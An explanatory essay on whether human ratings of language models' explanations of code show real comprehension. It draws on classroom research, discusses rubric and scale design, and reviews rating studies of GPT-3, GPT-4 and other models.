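# Do language models understand what code does? What human ratings of their explanations can show

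## What the question asks and why explanations are used to answer it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can describe in ordinary language what a piece of computer code does. Such a description is a functional explanation, which many papers call a code summary. Programmers ask for these explanations to save reading time. Researchers also ask models to explain sets of programs, have people score the explanations, and treat a high average score as a sign that the model understands code. The first research question in *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Fang, Miao and colleagues, 2023) is "Do LLMs understand source code?" Judging whether high scores are a sign of understanding requires a clear definition of "what the code does", and one short function shows why that is difficult.

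The Java function below is a shortened version of an exam exercise that Lister and Edwards (2010) reprint in *Teaching novice computer programmers*. It takes a list of whole numbers and returns a single number.

```java
float f(int[] a) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int x : a) {
        s = s + x;
    }
    return s / a.length;
}
```

One can explain f line by line: it sets s to zero, adds each number in the list to s, and returns s divided by the length of the list. This explanation is correct, but someone who knew only the grammar of Java could have written it. Teachers want a shorter answer. Lister and Edwards give a suitable one, which is that the method returns the average of the numbers.

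But f often fails to return the average. When Java divides one whole number by another it drops the fraction, so for the list [1, 2] the function returns 1.0 instead of 1.5. An empty list is an edge case, an input at the limit of what the code can handle, and it makes f try to divide by zero and stop with an error. The author almost certainly wanted neither result. (The word "float" in the top line means that f returns a number that can have a fractional part, so the author probably didn't want fractions dropped.) Returning the average is the function's intent, what its author meant it to do. Its behaviour is what it computes or changes when it runs, for every input. Roughly, f adds up the whole numbers in a list, divides by how many there are, discards any fraction, and fails on an empty list. That description is still incomplete, because a sum above about 2.1 billion doesn't fit in s and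 comes out wrong. Every explanation leaves something out, and somebody has to decide which omissions count as mistakes. The explanation that shows some insight also contains a false statement, although the plodding line-by-line one doesn't.

Comprehension here means the ability to track a program's behaviour well enough to explain it, predict it and notice when it changes.

### Why teachers ask students to explain code

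Programming teachers used explanations to test comprehension long before language models could write them. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) defines an "explain in plain English" question as one in which students see a segment of code and describe in ordinary language, at a high level, what it is doing. Much of the evidence about such questions comes from BRACElet, a project that began with a workshop in New Zealand in December 2004. Its members, who taught at universities in several countries, put the same types of question into their ordinary end-of-semester exams and analysed the answers together. The exams also tested tracing, where students work through code by hand and give the value it ends up with, and writing, where they produce code from a description.

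The project's first explaining question appears in *An Australasian Study of Reading and Comprehension Skills in Novice Programmers* (Whalley, Lister and colleagues, 2006). The question shows a loop that compares each number in a list with the next. A true-or-false variable starts as true, and the loop sets it to false whenever the earlier number of a pair is larger. The markers hoped for the answer that the code checks whether the list is sorted, though the word "sorted" appears nowhere in the code. Unlike a line-by-line paraphrase, this answer requires the reader to see that the loop covers every neighbouring pair, that one pair out of order makes the result false, and that nothing later can change it back to true.

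The project graded the answers with the SOLO taxonomy, a general classification of learning outcomes. An answer that describes most or all of the lines without connecting them is "multistructural", and one that gives the purpose of the whole is "relational". (*Counting the Trees in the Forest*, from 2025, is about ways to automate this classification.) In *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2006), Lister, Simon and colleagues put the sorting question to 108 first-semester students and eight educators. A third of the students gave a relational answer and half gave a multistructural one, whereas seven of the eight educators gave the purpose. The paper connects this with older research on expertise. Experts who are shown a chess position remember patterns of attack and defence, while novices remember the pieces one by one. Experienced programmers likewise remember code by its purpose.

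The students who went line by line may simply have misread the instruction, since "explain" does not obviously mean "state the purpose". Lister and colleagues reply that many students gave both kinds of answer, and that educators chose the purpose when given the same ambiguous wording. The reply is only partly convincing, because educators have a good idea of what examiners want. Later BRACElet exams explicitly told students to say what the function was for, not how it worked.

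One set of exam instructions warned students that the examiners had deliberately chosen uninformative variable names, so that students would have to work out the answer from the code. Lister and Edwards advise teachers to pick code with a purpose that an expert can easily deduce, that a programmer might reasonably have, and that takes less space to state than the code itself.

A relational answer states the code's purpose, and a student can give one without considering edge cases. Among the relational answers that Lister and Edwards reprint, one student adds that two equal neighbours still count as being in order. Another writes only that the code checks whether the values are ascending, which leaves it unclear whether equal neighbours count.

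Even experienced readers can recognise what code is for and still misjudge what it does. Lister and colleagues asked eight educators to think aloud about a loop that seems to count the numbers two sorted lists have in common. The loop works backwards from the end of the lists and stops before it reaches the first position. The lists in the question share three numbers, but the loop counts only two. Five of the educators reasoned from the loop's purpose, and two of them missed the early stop. In an earlier study of 615 students, 21% had answered "three" to the same question, and Lister and colleagues suspect that some of these students went wrong because they had seen what the code was for.

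So a single good explanation is a fallible sign of understanding. Teachers rely on explanations largely because students who explain code well also tend to be good at other tasks, such as tracing and writing it. *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) studied 146 students who had already answered some easier questions correctly. Each student explained four short functions, traced three pieces of code and wrote one program. Of the students with four good explanations, 70% wrote the program well, compared with 55% of those with three, 33% with two and 27% with one. One of the five students with no good explanations also did. Among students weak at both tracing and explaining, one in ten wrote good code, compared with 46% of those who could trace but not explain and 67% of those who did well at both. Students who could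 not trace usually could not explain either, and the authors wonder whether the five who could had made shrewd guesses.

Other groups have found the same link at very different strengths. In a 2008 study of 38 students by Lopez and colleagues, marks for explaining accounted for only 7% of the variation in marks for writing, but explaining and tracing loops together accounted for 46%. In *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills* (2009), Venables, Tan and Lister found that explaining alone accounted for 49% in a class of 32. When they left out the students with full marks on both explanations, the figure dropped to 6%. They concluded that the strength of the link depends a good deal on the exam questions. In all these studies students wrote their code on paper. *Ability to 'explain in plain english' linked to proficiency in computer-based programming* (2012) reports a strong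 correlation for students who wrote theirs at a computer.

It is less certain whether one skill comes before another. Lister (2020), in *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer*, holds that novices begin to reason about code abstractly only after they have mastered tracing. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, looked for such an order in the exam marks of more than 600 students. They compared 151 possible arrangements of four skills on each of four exams, and a simplified form of the arrangement that Lopez and colleagues had proposed ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th. The skills correlated so strongly that the researchers could not tell from the marks which was a prerequisite for which, and they stress that such correlations do not establish causes. A correlation may still be enough for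 a teacher who only wants a test, because a good explanation is evidence about a student's tracing and writing if the student comes from a population in which those skills go together.

### From a score to a claim about comprehension

Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, extended the classroom exercise to a model. They collected explanations of three functions from first-year students and from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had students judge a mixture of the two. Their study illustrates three terms. A rater is a person who scores, and the study had 954 of them. An item is one thing that a rater scores, in this case one explanation of one function. There were 54 items, and each rater saw four. A rating scale is a fixed set of ordered scores from which the rater picks one. For the statement that an explanation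 was an accurate summary of the code, raters chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers converted to the numbers 1 to 5.

Ratings on that scale still have to be interpreted. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts Michael Kane's approach from educational testing, which treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test that produced it. The approach is to state exactly what one wants to infer, then ask what would have to be true for the inference to hold. Someone might want to infer three claims from ratings of code explanations, each stronger than the last.

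The most modest claim is that this one explanation of one program is accurate. Anyone with the code and enough time can check it, once they have decided whether "returns the average" is an adequate description of a function like f.

That the model explains code of this kind reliably is a stronger claim, because it covers programs nobody has scored and further attempts at the same program. A model's answer can differ from one attempt to the next. In the multiple-choice test of code understanding described in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026), the researchers put each question to a model several times and take the majority answer. The claim also needs to specify the kind of code. As *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) points out, programs differ in difficulty, and an overall accuracy figure can hide the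 conditions under which comprehension begins to fail.

The strongest claim is that the model comprehends programs, which implies more than an ability to explain them. A model that comprehends f should be able to work out that f returns 1.0 for [1, 2], and its explanation should change if somebody changes the plus sign in the loop to a minus. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* tests comprehension in this wider sense by having models predict exact return values and answer questions about purpose, the roles of variables and edge cases.

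To get from a high average rating to comprehension, an argument has to pass through accuracy and reliability on the way, and it needs at least four premises:

1. Raters notice errors.
2. The programs in the study stand for the code people care about.
3. The explanations could not have come from names and familiar patterns alone.
4. Explaining goes with the other abilities in models as it does in people.

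A high score indicates an accurate explanation only if raters notice errors. Suppose a rater reads that f "returns the average", overlooks the dropped fraction and gives the explanation a 5, even though it is wrong about the behaviour. The premise allows for occasional mistakes like this, but it requires wrong explanations to score noticeably lower than right ones.

The premise about the choice of programs extends the result from the items in the study to other code. How strong the premise must be depends on the claim. The three functions that Leinonen and colleagues used each contain a single loop over a list. Applying the result to other beginners' exercises assumes that they resemble these three functions, and applying it to a company's payment system requires a much stronger assumption.

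The premise about names and patterns concerns where an explanation came from. *When Names Disappear* (2025) distinguishes the information in code's structure from the information in the words people put into it. The BRACElet examiners often chose uninformative words. By contrast, the functions in Leinonen and colleagues' study have names such as CountZeros and LargestValue, and the instructions told students to look at the names. The name of a third function, AverageNegativeValues, nearly states its purpose but doesn't indicate that the code divides by zero when the list holds no negative numbers. Familiar patterns can also reveal a function's purpose. Anyone who has read a few hundred averaging loops will recognise f at a glance and correctly identify what it was meant to do, whatever its last line does.

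The remaining premise is that the skills of explaining, tracing and writing code go together in models as they do in students. Researchers have measured all three in students and found them together, so a teacher can expect a student who explains code well to trace and write it tolerably well too. Checking whether the same holds for a model requires measuring its other skills separately, for instance by asking the model that called f an average what f returns for [1, 2].

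## How a study has people score explanations of code

Researchers make many decisions before anyone scores an explanation, and most of those decisions can raise or lower the scores even when the model stays the same.

### Programs, comments and prompts

Most studies draw their programs from a large public collection. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (Haque, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) used 210 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) chosen at random from over 90,000. Random selection keeps researchers from picking flattering examples, but the sample can only be as varied as the collection. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviewed 29 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which researchers prompted a language model to summarise code. In 21 of them the model summarised single functions or methods, and Java and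 Python were by far the most common languages.

Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. A comment directly above a function often says what the function does, and many studies use it as the reference summary, the human-written text they compare with the model's. A model that sees this comment can copy it. Comments inside the function are easier to overlook. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) searched 164,923 Java methods for inner comments that describe less than a quarter of a method's statements, and found usable ones in about 15% of the methods. Deleting all the comments still leaves the names of functions and variables, which can reveal just as much about what the code does.

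Researchers then choose the prompt, the instruction that goes to the model with the code. "Summarize the following code" encourages a one-sentence answer, which rarely has room for edge cases. If researchers also asked about unusual inputs, the same model would probably write a more complete explanation. Some researchers add a few examples of code with a good summary, and the model tends to imitate their style. A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so readers need to see the prompt. According to Farjana and colleagues, papers commonly report the model's settings but often omit the exact wording of the prompt. Companies also update their models, which can change the answers to the same prompt. The review recommends that researchers publish the prompts and the answers they received.

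### What the rubric asks about

The rubric, the written rules for scoring, determines which faults can lower an explanation's score. Haque and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed with three statements about each summary. One was "Independent of other factors, I feel that the summary is accurate." The other two were about completeness (whether important information was missing) and conciseness (whether there was a lot of unnecessary information). Raters chose from four answers, and the published results use a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for all three qualities.

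An example from the paper shows why it helps to score these qualities separately. A model summarised a method named buildSpatialQueryString as "build a query from the given string". The programmer's own comment added that the query was spatial and used the syntax of a particular plugin. On a scale where 4 is the worst score, raters gave the model's summary an average of 1.5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness, and the programmer's comment 2.5 and 3. The model did well on accuracy by saying very little, and nearly all of it was already in the method's name, which is why accuracy is weak evidence of comprehension when completeness is low.

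A completeness score is just as weak as evidence without an accuracy score. *EditSum* (2023) had raters score summaries for naturalness, usefulness and informativeness, meaning how much of the code's content a summary carries over. The paper concludes that informative summaries may still be redundant or partly incorrect, which limits how much they help a developer.

Conciseness and fluency are qualities of the writing that matter to anyone reading the explanation, but a model can write a short, fluent sentence about code it has misread.

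Similarity to a reference differs from other qualities because it depends on how good the reference is. Haque and colleagues had raters score the programmers' comments too, without telling them which texts came from programmers. The comments averaged 3.05 for accuracy, worse than the 2.64 for summaries from a fairly basic model (lower is better). A summary can therefore get a high similarity score by reproducing the faults of a poor comment.

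Usefulness seems closer to what developers want, but raters may be poor judges of it. Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues (2020) gave programmers comprehension tasks on methods with either a human-written or a machine-generated summary. Participants did better with the human-written summaries, but the researchers found no evidence that participants perceived a difference in quality.

A rubric for scoring explanations can leave out whether the explanation is true. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) had 226 people rate summaries of Java methods to check whether automatic measures, which mostly count the words a summary shares with a reference, agree with human judgement. Raters scored conciseness, fluency and "content adequacy", which Mastropaolo and Di Penta, who reused the data, define as the extent to which a summary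 lacks information needed to understand the code. Under these definitions, raters have no obvious place to record a false statement. They also gave each summary an overall score from 0 to 100, called a "direct assessment", which can be lowered by either a false statement or clumsy wording.

Of the 29 studies in the review by Farjana and colleagues, twelve used human raters, two used only a model judge (a language model that does the scoring), and fifteen used neither. The review's table of assessment designs names the scored qualities for eight of the twelve. Only three of those eight include accuracy, correctness or factuality by name. Three of the other five rated commit messages, which describe a change to a program, so the record for explanations of code is somewhat better than three out of eight. Of the remaining two, one scored relevance and coverage, and the other scored informativeness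 and naturalness.

Asking raters to score correctness separately can work. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), raters scored explanations of boundary pairs, which are neighbouring inputs that a program treats differently, for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. For one function, the model had invented something in one explanation, and the scores fell, with correctness falling most. But raters couldn't fully separate correctness from clarity. Several said that unclear wording made it hard to judge whether other explanations were correct.

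### The scales

| Scale | Example | What a score can express |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Mastropaolo and Di Penta, on whether a programmer's comment is a summary at all | Pass or fail, with no degrees |
| 1 to 4 | Haque and colleagues | Agreement or disagreement, with no middle option; 1 is best |
| 0 to 4 | *ESALE* | Five levels, with 2 in the middle |
| 1 to 5 | *Understanding on the Edge* | Five levels, with 3 in the middle |
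| 0 to 100 | Roy and colleagues | Fine differences in overall quality |

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ESALE*, compared their own summarisation model with two existing ones. A score of 3 is good on their scale, neutral on a scale from 1 to 5, and poor in the results of Haque and colleagues. Comparing averages across papers therefore requires checking where each scale starts and which end is best. Even that can be difficult, because papers can describe the same scale differently. Mastropaolo and Di Penta describe the shorter scale that Roy and colleagues used as running from 0 to 5, which is six levels, but Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, call it a five-point scale.

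A yes-or-no question suits accuracy best, provided the rubric defines what counts as a no. Unlike longer scales, it can't separate a nearly correct explanation from nonsense. The scale from 0 to 100 lets a rater record that one summary is slightly better than another, which is useful for ranking models. But few rubrics could define the difference between a 70 and a 75, so raters have to invent it. Evtikhiev and Sokolov report that Roy and colleagues used only scores from this scale to judge the automatic measures.

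In an earlier review, *Automatic Code Summarization*, Zhu and Pan (2019) report that one group of researchers dropped the usual criteria because they found them too fine-grained to show whether a developer would keep and use a comment.

Some studies have people rank explanations instead of scoring them. In *Enhancing Neural Code Representation With Additional Context* (Nguyen, Treude and Thongtanunam, 2025), two people ranked the summaries of each piece of code from best to worst, with ties allowed, separately for accuracy, content adequacy and conciseness. Ranking is easier than choosing a number, and the results don't depend on how harsh each rater is. But ranking can't establish that a model understands anything, because a wrong summary can still rank first if the others are worse.

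### Three explanations under two rubrics

The function below is easier to score than the averaging function f, because one sentence covers its whole behaviour.

```java
int g(int[] a) {
    int m = 0;
    for (int x : a) {
        if (x > m) m = x;
    }
    return m;
}
```

Its author presumably wanted the largest number in the list. Because m starts at 0, however, g returns 0 for the list [-3, -1], where the largest number is -1. Suppose a study collects three explanations:

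- **Exact:** "Returns the largest number in the list, or 0 if none of the numbers is positive."
- **Smooth:** "Finds and returns the largest number in the list."
- **Line by line:** "Sets m to 0, goes through the numbers in a, replaces m with the current number whenever that number is greater than m, and returns m."

A general quality rubric might score accuracy, conciseness and fluency from 1 to 5 and average the three. Under accuracy it gives a 5 to an explanation that is right for every input and a 4 to one that is right for ordinary inputs. A behaviour rubric might instead give a single score. An explanation gets a 5 if everything in it is true for every input and it says what the function achieves as a whole. It gets a 3 if everything is true but the reader has to work out the overall result, and a 1 if anything in it is false for some input. A careful rater could reasonably produce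 these scores:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Conciseness | Fluency | Average of the three | Behaviour rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Smooth | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Line by line | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 |

The smooth explanation ties for first under the general rubric and comes last under the behaviour rubric, although the rater notices the same error both times. Under the general rubric, an extra point for conciseness makes up for the point it loses on accuracy.

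The behaviour rubric is the better choice for a claim about comprehension, because the smooth explanation is what a model would write if it had recognised a familiar loop and ignored the starting value. Someone who writes documentation might still defend the general rubric, since most programmers would rather read the smooth sentence than the line-by-line one, and the error does no harm if no list in the program ever consists only of negative numbers. The behaviour rubric also has a weakness, because it gives a middling score to the line-by-line explanation, which, like the explanation of f, takes little more than the grammar of Java to write.

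### Recruiting raters and hiding the source

Raters need to read code well enough to notice errors. *PassSum* (2026) recruited five graduate students in software engineering who were not authors of the paper. Each had to have more than four years of Java experience, have worked on at least two Java projects and have good written English. Haque and colleagues paid thirty professional Java programmers 60 dollars an hour through a freelancing site. They avoided a cheaper crowdsourcing service because earlier research had found that its workers agreed with one another less. In the studies Farjana and colleagues reviewed, the panels range from two people to fifty, and in at least two studies the authors did the rating themselves.

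Raters usually train by doing a trial run. Nguyen and colleagues ran a pilot and then clarified the rubric. Their two raters ranked summaries for 30 pieces of code, discussed their differences and went on to the remaining 70. The human raters in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), who scored feedback on students' answers to code-reading questions, also went through calibration, which is practice in applying a rubric the same way. Discussing differences clears up misunderstandings about the rubric, but it also makes the raters less independent. If one persuades the other that edge cases don't matter, they will agree perfectly and both miss the fault in g. The programmers in the study by Haque and colleagues had no contact with each other.

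Raters who know that a machine wrote an explanation may judge it more harshly or more generously, so studies usually hide the source. Fang, Sun and colleagues showed summaries from three models alongside the programmer's own, and varied the positions of the three so that their labels didn't identify the model. Showing the programmer's summary saves effort, but it lets raters compare summaries without reading the code. Haque and colleagues avoided this problem by first showing either the model's summary or the programmer's, chosen at random. Raters answered questions about its accuracy, completeness and conciseness before seeing the other summary, then judged how similar the two were.

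They also put the 210 methods in random order. The task took about three and a half hours, so with a fixed order every rater would have been tired for the same methods. Raters had roughly one minute per method, which is enough to read a short method and judge whether a summary sounds right, but they had little time to check what the method does with, for example, a list of negative numbers.

### Combining the scores

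Most studies then average the scores. Haque and colleagues averaged all the scores a summary received for each quality, but did not combine the qualities. Fang, Sun and colleagues, who had five raters for each summary, also reported a single average over four qualities. Their model averaged 2.92 out of 4 on Java code. Its highest score was 3.30 for naturalness, and without that quality the average would be 2.79.

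An average over many explanations can hide the most serious failures. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that gets 4s for half of its explanations and 5s for the other half averages 4.5, and so does a model that gets seven 5s for every 1. If a 1 means that the explanation is wholly wrong, the second model misleads its reader one time in eight, while the first never does. The median, or middle score, is even more misleading because it favors the second model, at 5 compared with 4.5 for the first. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, does show the difference, at 0.5 for the first model and about 1.3 for the second.

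The tie at 4.5 also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The scores are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. If the rubric had numbered its lowest score 0 and left the others unchanged, the second model would average 4.375 and rank below the first. Mastropaolo and Di Penta avoid this problem with ordered logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a score falling at or below each level and uses only the order of the levels. A simpler remedy is to report how many explanations received each score.

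Averaging scores across raters can also hide errors. In the study by Haque and colleagues, two people who rated the same summary chose the same answer only about 45% of the time. The researchers argue that such disagreement often reflects a legitimate range of opinion, so they average the scores rather than force a consensus or discard any. That is reasonable for conciseness, since programmers differ in how much detail they want, but whether an explanation is accurate is often a matter of fact. Suppose four raters give the smooth explanation of g a 5 for accuracy, and a fifth tries the list [-3, -1] and gives it a 1. The average is 4.2, although only the fifth rater has found the error. A study can guard against this by asking anyone who gives a low accuracy score to write down an input for which the explanation fails. The researchers can then run the code on that input to check.

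## What human raters have said about models' explanations

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers in at least ten studies asked people to judge large language models' explanations of code. The raters mostly found the explanations accurate. They were less satisfied with how much the explanations covered and, in the one study where they were asked about it, with how well the explanations showed why the code works. Nine of the ten studies used models from before 2025, which newer models have since replaced. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what a current model can do, but better evidence about what ratings can measure.

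### Accuracy

One of the highest averages comes from one of the earliest studies. *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (MacNeil, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that added explanations by GPT-3 to the online textbook of a web development course in Finland. Students who clicked a button under one of 13 pieces of code saw an explanation and a form for rating statements about it from 1 to 5. Their ratings of the statement "the explanation matched the code" averaged 4.5.

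That average comes from only 29 ratings. The sliders started at 3, and the researchers threw out any form on which both sliders were still at 3, because they couldn't tell whether the student was neutral or hadn't answered. This may have removed some genuine neutral ratings, which would raise the average. The researchers had also tried Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, but chose GPT-3 because its explanations were more helpful, so the 4.5 is for the model and prompts that already looked best to them.

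The code was probably easy for these students. On some forms, they rated whether they had known what the code did before reading the explanation, and the average was 4.6. That makes them competent judges, but they had little to learn from the explanations. Their ratings for usefulness were lower, at 3.8 and 3.9 for two versions of the question.

Leinonen and colleagues had far more raters, 954 first-year students, and their results were less favorable to the model. GPT-3's explanations averaged 4.0 for accuracy and 4.12 for being easy to understand, while students' explanations averaged 3.78 and 3.75. A randomly chosen accuracy rating of a GPT-3 explanation is higher than one of a student explanation about 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

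Even this modest lead depends on which student explanations GPT-3's were compared with. For each function, the researchers took three explanations from the shortest tenth of the class's answers, three from the longest tenth and three from the rest. Two thirds of the sampled explanations were therefore unusually short or long, compared with a fifth of the class's answers. The model may also have relied on names in the code, such as CountZeros.

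Raters who can only answer yes or no also tend to approve. Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, used five programs typical of introductory courses, including one that computes the area of a circle and one that fills a bingo board. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, a smaller model from Meta, explained versions of each in Java, Python and C++. Two graduate students judged a sample of 200 explanations and marked 93% as correct, including 97% of GPT-3.5's, 96% of GPT-4's and 88% of Llama 2's. The share also varied with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the highest temperature in the sample, the students marked only 71% of the explanations as correct.

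Fang and colleagues used more realistic programs. They removed the comments from C, JavaScript and Python files that ranged from a few lines to over 10,000. Four graduate students, each with more than five years of programming experience, compared GPT-4's explanations with the files and judged 97.4% of the explanations correct. But a single verdict of "correct" can hardly cover every detail of a file several thousand lines long.

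GPT-4 sometimes recognised the software. It correctly identified one file as part of Heron, a data-processing system from Twitter, although the word "Twitter" appeared nowhere in the code. It also said that a stock market program used a package called pandas, which the program never loads, possibly because it was familiar with programs that load pandas alongside the other packages in the file. Fang and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised detailed explanations of individual functions. They also gave it a browser extension from January 2024, too new to be in its training data, and it explained each function correctly. A single extension is only weak evidence that GPT-4 doesn't rely entirely on memory.

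The explanations that the students accepted became the answer key for the other models. GPT-4 compared a description from the key with one from another model and judged, without seeing the code, whether they fitted programs with "roughly similar functionalities". By this test GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, while three smaller models did much worse and often just repeated the code. The method's weakness is that any mistake the students overlooked in GPT-4's explanations went into the key, so a correct explanation from another model would conflict with it. Requiring only rough similarity reduces this problem, but it also lets through explanations that are wrong about edge cases.

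The score closest to perfect comes from a study of COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks and government agencies still use. Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, combined two models. Granite, an IBM model, explains each function. If the function calls others, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then adds what those do. Two of the authors scored explanations of 54 functions from 0 to 1, in steps of a quarter, for freedom from hallucination (false or invented statements). The average was 0.995, so one explanation must have lost a quarter of a point while the other 53 got full marks.

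### Completeness

The same raters scored the explanations lower on completeness. In the study by Oli and colleagues, they judged 82% of the explanations complete, 77% specific, and only 58% concise. A specific explanation was one that dealt with the program at hand and not just the general method behind it.

The ratings depended largely on the prompt. When the researchers asked "Can you summarize this code?", 93% of the explanations were concise and 43% were complete. When they asked for "a detailed explanation of the purpose", all of the explanations were complete and 46% were concise. A low completeness score may therefore reflect what the prompt asked for rather than something the model missed in the code.

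But the length of the answer can't be the whole reason. Lei and colleagues also scored how much of the developer's own comment each explanation covered. The average was 0.773, so the explanations left out nearly a quarter of the comment's content on average, even though they were several times as long. Half of the comments in the collection had ten words or fewer, and the models could use up to 75.

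Some of the missing information may not have been in the code. Lei and colleagues also had their system explain whole projects. One of these, zECS, is described in its documentation as a caching service, which keeps data ready for other programs to fetch quickly, but the system's explanation didn't make this clear. The researchers found that all the project's COBOL files handle web requests, and they note that the wider purpose isn't evident from the code. Their scores for explanations of 72 COBOL files are consistent with this, averaging 1.00 for functionality and 0.85 for purpose.

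*On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (Guelman, Leal and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the large software engineering conference ICSE, also compares a model's comments with programmers' own. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write comments for 142 classes and 273 methods from three well-known Java projects. They used only files newer than the model's training data, so it couldn't have memorised the originals. Two of the authors scored each comment from 1 (entirely wrong) to 4 (conveys everything in the original), with 2 meaning it needed major changes and 3 minor ones.

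The model's comments got a 4 in 58.8% of cases, a 3 in 21.4%, a 2 in 17.1% and a 1 in 2.7%. The comments rated 4 were at least equivalent to the programmers' originals, and they include the 27.7% that were superior. The paper's summary reports 58.8% as equivalent and 27.7% as superior, which could be misread as 86.5% in total. About 41% of the comments fell short of the originals.

Most of those comments were incomplete rather than simply wrong. For example, one method sets how long a program waits before shutting down. The original comment explains what happens if a new task arrives during the wait and how long the wait is by default. The model wrote only that the method sets the length of the wait, and its comment got a 2. The model had seen only the method, so it may have had no way of knowing the rest. Its comment on another method got a 1. The original comment says that this method always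 stops with an error and leaves the data unchanged. The model mentioned the error but also wrote that the method replaces every value, presumably because other versions of the operation do.

Experts who judge explanations without a programmer's comment beside them also find gaps. In *CLAP*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model that analyses compiled programs on a large number of explanations from GPT-3.5 and from a smaller model that they had trained to imitate it. Five experts rated 50 explanations from each of these two models as exemplary (4), acceptable with minor omissions (3), missing most of the key points (2) or containing essentially nothing accurate about what the code does (1). GPT-3.5 averaged 3.14 and the smaller model 3.00, and the most common score for both was 3, so the typical explanation was acceptable but slightly incomplete. Here too the prompt was partly responsible,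 since it had asked for a concise summary without the detailed steps.

### Why the code works

A complete and accurate description can still leave out the idea that makes a program work. In *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*, Li, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) took 50 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each problem with a correct solution to explain. The person who wrote the solution then scored the explanation from -2 (very poor) to 2 (excellent) on ten questions, including "How much does the LLM understand the key idea behind the solution?"

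Across all the questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.81 and GPT-4 averaged 1.30, or 3.81 and 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two models were close on describing the solution and being useful, at 1.16 and 1.36. But GPT-3.5 scored near zero or below on explaining why the solution is correct, on clarity and on understanding. GPT-4 scored 0.68 to 0.88 points higher on these questions.

One of the problems gives a list of positive and negative numbers and asks whether it can be put in ascending order by repeatedly picking a positive and a negative number and swapping their signs. The solution moves all the minus signs to the front of the list and checks whether the result is in order. This works because repeated swaps can put the minus signs anywhere, and negative numbers must come first in a sorted list. GPT-3.5 described the steps of the code correctly, but when it had to say why the solution was correct,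 it mostly repeated those steps and never mentioned that swaps can move the signs anywhere.

The raters had written the solutions themselves, so they knew the key idea and were unusually good judges. But when they scored understanding, they were still scoring a text. If an explanation leaves out the key idea, a rater can't tell whether the model failed to grasp it or only failed to mention it. In this study, the model more likely failed to grasp it, because the prompt explicitly asked why the solution was correct.

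*Evaluating the Quality of Code Comments Generated by Large Language Models* (Fan, Lekshmi Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap between detail and insight, but in the same direction. Four experts scored comments on 30 easy Java solutions from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's comments averaged 4.28 for providing details of the code, and human experts' comments averaged 4.03. The human experts' comments scored higher for clarifying what the code does, averaging 4.13 compared with 3.90 for GPT-3.5, 3.75 for GPT-4 and 2.85 for Llama 2. The researchers regard GPT-4 and the human experts as comparable overall, so this reversal is only suggestive.

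Li and colleagues also tested explanations without human raters, by checking whether they helped a model solve the problem. GPT-3.5 had ten attempts at each of 165 contest problems and solved 6.1% of them when given only the problem. The researchers then gave it part of an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written when shown a correct solution. Where they could, they used an explanation of a different solution for each attempt.

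| What the model received with the problem | Problems solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1% |
| The name of the algorithm | 6.1% |
| A one-sentence description of the solution | 13.9% |
| A general explanation of the solution | 23.6% |
| A step-by-step description of the solution | 42.4% |

The test shows that the descriptions contained a good deal of correct information, whatever raters thought of them. It is weaker evidence of insight, because the step-by-step descriptions helped most, and a step-by-step description of a correct program is nearly the program itself. Among the programs GPT-3.5 wrote that passed the problem's sample tests, 27.9% of those written from one-sentence descriptions gave a wrong answer on the full set of tests, compared with 11.4% of those written from step-by-step descriptions. Li and colleagues suspect that one sentence has no room for edge cases.

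### Obfuscated code

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard for people to follow. Companies use it to protect their code, and criminals use it to hide what theirs does. Fang and colleagues obfuscated their JavaScript files in five ways and asked the models to explain the obfuscated versions. The mildest method replaced the names in the code with random strings and moved pieces of text elsewhere in the file. Others also inserted useless code or disguised the order in which the steps run.

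GPT-4's accuracy reached 87%, and the mildest method made little difference to it. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 could handle code processed with Wobfuscator, a tool that turns parts of a program into WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run. Long files caused more mistakes than short ones.

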